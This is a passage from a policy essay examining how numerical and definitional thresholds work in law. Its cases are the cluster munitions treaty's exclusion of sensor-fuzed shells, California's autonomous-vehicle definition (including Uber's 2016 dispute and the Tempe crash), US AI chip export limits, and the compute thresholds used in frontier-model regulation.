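5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down and leaves the device unable to work.

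Manufacturers had already designed weapons like this. In the 1980s, Western armies wanted artillery that could destroy large numbers of Soviet-bloc tanks, and EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!* traces the German SMArt 155 shell to that demand. The shell releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute and scan the ground with infrared and radar sensors. If one detects something that matches its stored profile of a vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the roof. Otherwise it should destroy itself. The Franco-Swedish BONUS and the American SADARM work similarly.

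Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, applied the criteria to five weapons:

| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 shell (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Excluded from the ban |
| BONUS shell (France and Sweden) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Excluded from the ban |
| SADARM shell (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Excluded from the ban |
| CBU-105 bomb (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Banned |
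| RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Banned |

The three excluded shells were all in development by 1989, so the negotiators fitted the rule to existing weapons, much as the Washington conference had based its cruiser limit on Britain's Hawkins class. France, Germany and Sweden, whose companies make two of the shells, took part in the Dublin negotiations. Rheinmetall, which co-owns the company that makes SMArt, has a treaty excerpt on its website, *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), that includes all five criteria.

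### Whether the cluster exclusion matches the harm

Riordan thinks the exclusion is narrow and justified, because weapons with as few as two submunitions "clearly do not produce" the wide-area effects and risks that the treaty addresses. The numbers support his view even if manufacturers exaggerate the weapons' reliability. Borrie describes a French artillery shell, the Ogre, that carried 63 submunitions of 244 grams each. If 10% of them failed, each shell would leave about six unexploded. At the same failure rate, SMArt or BONUS shells, which carry two submunitions each, would leave one unexploded for every five shells fired. France withdrew the Ogre from service in connection with signing the treaty.

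The limits on number and weight still produce odd results. The CBU-105 is banned, even though it meets the other three criteria and Jenzen-Jones considers it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons. He adds that a Russian rocket carrying five of the same submunitions as the banned RBK-500 bomb would be legal if they have the required self-deactivating feature, which he could not confirm. A launcher firing its full load of 12 rockets would release 60 submunitions, four times as many as the bomb. This is possible because the treaty's limit on number applies to each munition, although the danger to civilians depends on how many submunitions land in the area.

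The criteria on self-destruction and self-deactivation require a weapon to have certain parts, but do not require proof that those parts work. When negotiators adopted the treaty, no army had used SMArt or BONUS in combat, and SADARM had seen limited use. American forces fired 108 SADARM shells in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed 48 vehicles, so at most about 22% of the 216 submunitions destroyed a vehicle each. The rest may have missed, found no target and destroyed themselves, or failed. Jenzen-Jones reproduces a photograph of one that lay unexploded. SADARM meets the treaty's criteria even though the US Army had stopped buying it in 2000, largely because of cost and unreliable submunitions.

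There was already good reason to distrust claims about self-destruction. Israel had used M85 bomblets in Lebanon, including a version that was supposed to destroy itself. Supporters of the M85 cited failure rates of about 1%, but specialists who examined strike sites put the figure nearer 10%. An American airman who had called in CBU-105 strikes in 2003 said the bomb had "a zero dud rate", but Jenzen-Jones says evidence from real use contradicts this. However, bomb-disposal experts told Jenzen-Jones that the CBU-105's unexploded submunitions were far safer to deal with than ordinary ones.

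The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* describes drone videos from Ukraine in the summer of 2022 that showed strikes on Russian vehicles. Viewers attributed many of these strikes to SMArt or BONUS. The videos suggest that the sensors can find vehicles in a real war, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people rarely film or post submunitions that fail.

Of the five criteria, the requirement to "detect and engage a single target object" is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. A BONUS submunition can search 32,000 square metres in less than four seconds, and no person picks the vehicle it attacks, so it counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The criteria exempt a cluster munition from the ban only if its submunitions find their own targets. This gave governments that wanted to replace their old stocks with something similar a reason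 to buy such weapons.

The criteria don't require a submunition to recognize a *military* target. According to Jenzen-Jones, newer models are better at telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but older models still in service have only a limited ability to do so. A submunition could destroy a bus, kill everyone on board and still meet all five criteria, because it would hit only one object and leave nothing unexploded. The law of war still applies to whoever fires it, and many countries must conduct a legal review before they adopt a new weapon, but neither requirement is a specific rule on how well a submunition must distinguish a tank from a bus.

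On balance, the exclusion matches the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. The negotiators were trying to stop armies from leaving fields full of unexploded bomblets, and SMArt or BONUS would leave far fewer, even on a pessimistic estimate. But the treaty addressed that problem by favoring weapons that raise another, autonomous targeting, six years before governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. Requiring independent tests in realistic conditions, in addition to the five criteria, would have addressed the doubts about reliability and could also have covered target recognition.

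A reliability standard alone would have been easier to abandon. The United States did not join the treaty, but in 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because it still didn't have enough replacements.

Like the biological convention, the cluster treaty has no inspectors. Its criteria would still be much easier to check than a government's intentions, because anyone who takes a shell apart can count and weigh the submunitions. Members report their stocks of banned munitions to the UN but don't have to report excluded ones. Campaign groups do most of the checking, and ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) calls their work the "de facto monitoring regime".

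The treaty binds only its members, which do not include the United States, Russia or Ukraine. Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026) reports that the members held their third review conference in Laos in September 2026. The members condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). The official also accused Thailand of firing 6 to 7 million submunitions, including M85s, into Cambodia.

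## Driver assistance and the definition of an autonomous vehicle

California's definition of an autonomous vehicle is harder to apply than the design criteria for cluster munitions because it depends on whether the car needs a person to monitor it, which an inspector can't tell by looking at the car.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
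|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drive |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

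Systems up to Level 2 count as driver assistance, and those at Level 3 and above count as automated driving. A higher level doesn't always mean a more capable car. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which California approved in 2023, is Level 3, although it worked only on certain highways at up to 40 mph. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle city streets but is Level 2, because the driver must watch the road throughout.

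### California's definition

California has regulated autonomous vehicles since 2012. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), covers technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It excludes adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar systems that can't drive the car without a person's control or monitoring. The exclusion helped California avoid Nevada's mistake of covering ordinary new cars. The current text also limits "autonomous vehicle" to Levels 3 to 5.

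A company that tests an autonomous vehicle in California needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and $5 million in insurance. Before the public can use the car, the company needs a further approval, for which it must certify, among other things, that the car stores its sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. None of these requirements apply to driver assistance.

### Uber's argument in 2016

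On December 14, 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, and the California DMV ordered it to stop the same day. The permit cost only $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, and more than 20 other companies had one. Uber replied that its cars were not autonomous under California law. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, compared them to Teslas with Autopilot and said they "still require monitoring by a vehicle operator at all times", as Rappler reported.

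Uber's reading would have made much of the law pointless. The statute requires a test driver to sit behind the wheel and monitor the car, so if monitoring took a car outside the definition, that requirement would apply to no car. But the wording gave Uber's reading some support, because the definition depends on what a car is capable of, and a prototype that still makes dangerous mistakes arguably can't drive without monitoring yet.

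The DMV didn't need a court ruling to stop Uber's test. On December 21 it revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars because they weren't marked as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them, and obtained a California permit the following March.

California later rewrote its testing rules to cover prototypes more clearly. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) defined a test vehicle as one that performs the driving task but needs continuous human supervision. The same rules excluded driver assistance that needs "active monitoring", so it was still hard to tell a supervised prototype from a supervised product. Under the DMV's newer *Order to Adopt*, a monitor's presence does not affect a test vehicle's status, and the rules also cover cars "designed with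 the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above.

### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

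The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks and labelled her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to suppress its response for one second and to leave emergency braking to the operator.

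The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

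Uber had made the operator's job harder. About five months earlier it had removed the second employee from each car, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. Its software also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

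Arizona required nothing extra of companies that tested with an operator on board, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. California's rules might not have prevented it, since they required operator training and crash reports but not a second person in the car. After the crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance asking companies to use a second operator or provide enhanced training when testing above 25 mph.

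In March 2019 Arizona prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). They later charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Why Tesla and Waymo have different duties

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla sells its software to customers who must supervise it. California's definition therefore treats them very differently:

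| | Waymo's driverless taxi | Customer's Tesla with supervised software |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 | 2 |
| DMV permit | Required | Not required |
| Insurance | $5 million | Ordinary car insurance |
| Crash reports to the DMV | Required | Not required |
| Federal crash reports | Serious crashes and many minor ones | Serious crashes only |
| Responsible for driving safely | The company | The driver |

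Tesla told the California DMV that its city-driving software was Level 2, and the department at first agreed. In January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, partly because of videos showing dangerous use. The department's rules now let it use such evidence, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and "media sources", to classify a car.

Tesla's position resembles Uber's in that Tesla has long said its software will eventually drive without supervision, so the regulation's words "designed with the goal" might cover that software. But the statute excludes systems that can't drive without monitoring, and the regulation can't override it.

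The current definition of an autonomous vehicle also has the odd result that an Uber employee with three weeks' training needed a permit to supervise a prototype in California, while a Tesla customer can supervise unfinished software with no special training. Tesla's software is a commercial product, but this doesn't make the customer any better at noticing its mistakes.

### Regulating the name

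California turned to advertising law instead. In July 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A state law that took effect in January 2023 also bars manufacturers and dealers from marketing driver assistance in a way that would make a reasonable person think it was fully autonomous.

In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been misleading and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. The DMV dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla now sells "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

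A clearer name may stop some drivers from trusting the software too much. But advertising law doesn't require anyone to test the software before Tesla releases it or to report crashes to the state. It also does little for drivers who understand the warnings but still get bored.

### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, chose a broader scope. Its June 2021 order required named companies to report crashes involving either Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies initially had 24 hours to report the most serious crashes, according to FleetOwner.

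The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and gives companies five days to report certain crashes. It treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished product is meant to be one, "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", so Uber's 2016 argument would fail under that definition.

The amendment changed which crashes companies must report:

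| Crash | Level 2 | Levels 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Reportable before and after | Reportable before and after |
| None of these, but a vehicle needs towing | Reportable only until June 2025 | Reportable before and after |
| Lesser crash with damage above $1,000 | Never reportable | Reportable monthly before and after |
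| Lesser crash with damage of $1,000 or less | Never reportable | Reportable before; now only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |

If another driver taps a stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, for example, the company no longer has to report it. This loses little information about the robotaxi's driving. The change for Level 2 is harder to defend. A car that steers itself into a barrier may need towing even if the air bags don't deploy and nobody goes to hospital, and such a crash could reveal a defect before it kills someone. Consumer Reports criticized this change and argued that the government should be strengthening the programme. NHTSA wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens, and it says that automated driving needs stricter reporting because its level of automation is higher.

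Investigators can use the reports to spot a pattern, but not to determine which company's cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Many Level 2 cars also send little data to their makers, so the makers may never learn of a crash.

The federal data contain neither the miles driven nor the share of crashes that go unreported, and both are needed to compare companies' crash rates. Suppose company A reports 100 crashes in a billion miles and company B reports 20 in 50 million. B reports fewer crashes, but its rate is 0.4 per million miles, compared with 0.1 for A. But if A learns of only a fifth of its crashes, its actual rate is 0.5, which is worse than B's.

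Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the software version and the description of the crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, but that the public version of the report was redacted.

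NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls at any level of automation. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, a self-driving company, after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride recalled 223 vehicles that August (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*). In September the agency began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, over five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). These investigations can lead to recalls, but they usually come after people have crashed, whereas California's permits apply before a car goes on the road.

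### Whether supervision justifies the carve-out

One reason to exclude supervised systems is that a driver who is watching the road can correct the software's mistakes. The driver also has a licence and insurance, and can be sued or prosecuted. Uber's record gives this some support. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber. Another reason is that millions of cars have Level 2 systems, and the DMV could hardly review them all as it reviews robotaxis.

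The objection is that automation makes people worse at the job the law gives them. To test this, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them driving, in a study published in 2020. Ten had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and ten had a Range Rover with only adaptive cruise control. By the end of the month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

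The study was small and measured behaviour rather than crashes. The drivers also chose when to switch the system on, so they may have used it mostly on easy roads. Still, the results fit other research. The NTSB cites studies of aviation and industrial control rooms in which people were worse at noticing failures when the automation rarely failed. Patriot crews had a similar problem.

Better software can improve safety less than expected because drivers may pay less attention when it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and an alert driver misses one in 1,000 of them, which results in a crash every 100,000 miles. An improved system makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its bored driver misses one in 20, which results in a crash every 200,000 miles. The software makes mistakes one-hundredth as often, but the car is only twice as safe. If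 the bored driver instead misses one in five, there is a crash every 50,000 miles, and the car is more dangerous than it was before the improvement.

Manufacturers can share legal responsibility with drivers. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla one-third of the blame for a 2019 death and two-thirds to the driver, who had been using Autopilot and was reaching for his dropped phone. But the verdict came six years after the death, and such verdicts are a poor substitute for checking beforehand how well a system keeps its driver attentive.

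The evidence supports exempting Level 2 cars from the full permit system, but not from all advance checks. A regulator could require manufacturers to show that their cars detect an inattentive driver and respond in time. In 2017 the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect and respond to inattention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

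The federal government is addressing autonomous vehicles before driver assistance. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Tesla plans to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of its robotaxi fleet and within that fleet's service areas, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). In California, a car that joined the fleet would need the permits that its owner does not need now.

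## Computing thresholds for AI chips and frontier models

American export controls on AI chips and the laws on frontier models both use numerical thresholds, which are easier to check than whether a car needs supervision. These thresholds also give companies exact figures to design around.

### The 2022 limits and the chips built to avoid them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China in a rule of October 7. It feared that China would use them to design weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens. Exporters needed a license, which officials would usually refuse, for any chip that met both of these conditions:

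- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- It had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

The bureau included the data rate because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. A chip with slow connections is less useful for this, even if it calculates quickly.

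Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, met both conditions. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did the same calculations but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022). The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600, so Nvidia pointed out that the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit. It later made the H800, a similar version of its faster H100. Fortune (2023) describes the A800 and H800 as tailor-made for the Chinese market.

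| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Data rate (GB/s) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | License needed | License needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | License needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | License needed | License needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free | License needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free | Free |

The slower connections lengthen training fairly little. If A100s spend 10% of a training run exchanging data and 90% calculating, the same run takes 5% longer on A800s, because the exchanges take 1.5 times as long. Under the same assumption, replacing H100s with H800s makes the run 12.5% longer. Engineers can reduce the delay further by having chips calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model released in December 2024 that rivaled the best American models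 of the time.

Other controls still applied to the A800. The 2022 rule required licenses for many chips, including less powerful ones, if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. It also tightened controls on 28 Chinese organizations that the bureau already considered dangerous. But these controls depended on who the buyer was and what the seller knew, so an ordinary Chinese internet company could buy A800s for its data centers without a license.

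### The 2023 redefinition

The bureau removed the data rate from its test in October 2023. It had concluded that the China-specific chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET. A data center chip now needed a license if it scored 4,800 or more, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption.

A second limit covered chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), describes this measure as a way to "preempt future workarounds". Without it, a company could replace one chip that scored 4,800 with three that scored 1,600 each. CSET suggests that officials added density because a limit of 1,600 alone would have covered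 discontinued data center chips and gaming chips that they did not want to restrict.

For example, a chip with a performance score of 1,800 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6 and needs a license. If the maker spreads the same performance over 600 square millimeters, the density falls to 3 and the chip needs no license. The maker has to use extra silicon to avoid the rule, which makes the chip more expensive. Chips that fell slightly short of these limits went into a middle tier, where an exporter had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a license.

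Nvidia designed chips to fall just under the new limits too. For data center chips of moderate density, the middle tier began at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. Nvidia kept the H20's density at about 2.9 by using a large chip and leaving much of its computing capacity unused. For gaming chips, the middle tier began at 4,800. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made an RTX 4090 D for China that scored about 4,700.

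The redefinition still worked much better than the original rule. An H800 had the same performance score as an H100, while an H20 had 15% of it. A Chinese company would have needed more than six H20s to match the computing power of one H800. However, the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which helps a chip run a finished model, and the 2023 limits did not cover memory speed. The U.S. government required licenses for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them.

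Each revision also made the rule more complicated. Companies had already told the bureau that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 version and that others would avoid legal sales for fear of breaking it. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau rejected the first complaint but simplified how companies calculate a chip's score. It also defended introducing the rules quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

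### Chip controls in 2026

The numerical limits now matter less than the decisions officials make about each sale. In January 2026 the Trump administration began considering license applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. To qualify, a chip had to score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, a competing chip, scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the new cutoffs to fit existing products.

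AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies and charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Beijing has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

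The export rules had also left out rented computing. CSET noted in 2023 that a Chinese company could still use restricted chips by renting time on them from a foreign cloud provider. The bureau did not address this until 2026, when its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

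The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Computing is significant if the chips' combined performance score exceeds 12 million.

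The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. If they run at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit calculations, they perform roughly 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a customer would need more than a year to train a model with 10^25 operations, the threshold for the EU's strictest duties on general-purpose AI models. The limit therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips to run models and train modest ones.

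The bureau tried to prevent companies from splitting up the work by applying the limit to groups of data centers that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. But a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing from several unconnected data centers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers, so the threshold could influence how companies arrange their networks.

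The same rule formally repealed most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had said it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights (learned numerical values) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

### The thresholds for frontier models

Laws on frontier models count the total operations used in training, however many chips perform them and however long they take.

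| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents; larger companies must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
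| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

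The EU AI Act presumes that a model above the compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or effects are equivalent, based on criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. Developers of models without systemic risk have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general enough for these duties to apply.

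Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. When the company doesn't know the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses one-third of the 10^25 threshold instead.

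Very few modifiers will reach the one-third threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. The rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and someone who did that while staying below the threshold would not become responsible for the model.

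California's law has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate smaller models. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models could turn out to be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 does count later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer toward the total, and the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

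The revenue threshold, unlike the computing threshold, is meant to reserve the heavier duties for companies that can afford them. It counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid those duties by putting its model in a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of what an AI company can spend. Safe Superintelligence, an American startup, raised $2 billion from investors in 2025 before it had a product. A company in that position could train a frontier model and still avoid the safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

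New York's legislature passed a bill with a different test in June 2025. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments largely adopted California's definitions.

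The revoked executive order was the only one of the four to set a separate threshold for a type of model. Its threshold for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, was a thousandth of the general one.

### Calculating a model's training compute

Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

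*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that the formula works best for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so developers count only those, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. The report's estimate leaves out part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which came to about 2% of the total.

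DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls just below the European line on this calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

The training compute for DeepSeek's model was 3% below the 10^25 threshold. Training the same model on 35 trillion tokens, two trillion more, would have raised it to 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold, but would not have made a safe model dangerous.

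| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below | No |
| V4-Pro with more data (hypothetical) | 49 billion | 35 trillion | 1.03 × 10^25 | Just above | No |
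| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

V4-Pro's legal status is less certain than it appears in the table, because the calculation covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The EU also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data and to train the model further, including by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses a method that comes to about ten operations per parameter for each token the model writes during practice: two to write it, two for a second model to evaluate it and six to learn from it. At that rate, about 600 billion tokens of practice would have taken V4-Pro over the EU threshold.

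DeepSeek's (2026) documentation for V4 gives the number of parameters but not the training compute. It may be a coincidence that V4-Pro's pre-training compute figure narrowly misses the threshold. The Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in developers' estimates, ten times the size of that gap.

Regulators could check a developer's figure for training computation against the chips it used, but they would have to know what percentage of the chips' theoretical top speed went to useful training calculations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts this at 21% once training was running steadily, and at 18% when delays after restarts are included. A regulator who assumed 40% instead of 18% would overestimate the total by a factor of more than two.

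### Why training compute can misjudge capability

Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. If the amount required halves every year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026. The European threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, which used less than a tenth of the computing and beat Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek ran.

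DeepSeek has since repeated this with its own models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters performs close to or better than V4-Pro on several reasoning and coding tests. It attributes part of the improvement to better selection of training data. Even with 16 billion parameters active throughout, the model would have needed to train on more than 100 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations.

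Distillation also allows developers to benefit from computing already used to train another model. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its larger R1 model. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The fine-tuning took very little computing. A law can count the computing used to produce the examples, as the EU's does for synthetic data, but that still leaves out most of the computing used to train the larger model.

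A model can also become more capable after training if its user uses more compute to run it. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts. If the user runs it 50 times and a program checks the answers, the chance of at least one correct solution is about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. The extra runs don't add to the model's training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that the extra compute could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it.

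Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can easily check the answers, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* acknowledges that an older model might be unable to use 100,000 times as much computing. If the legal total included the computing used to run a model, the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. A developer can't know when it releases a model how much computing each customer will use.

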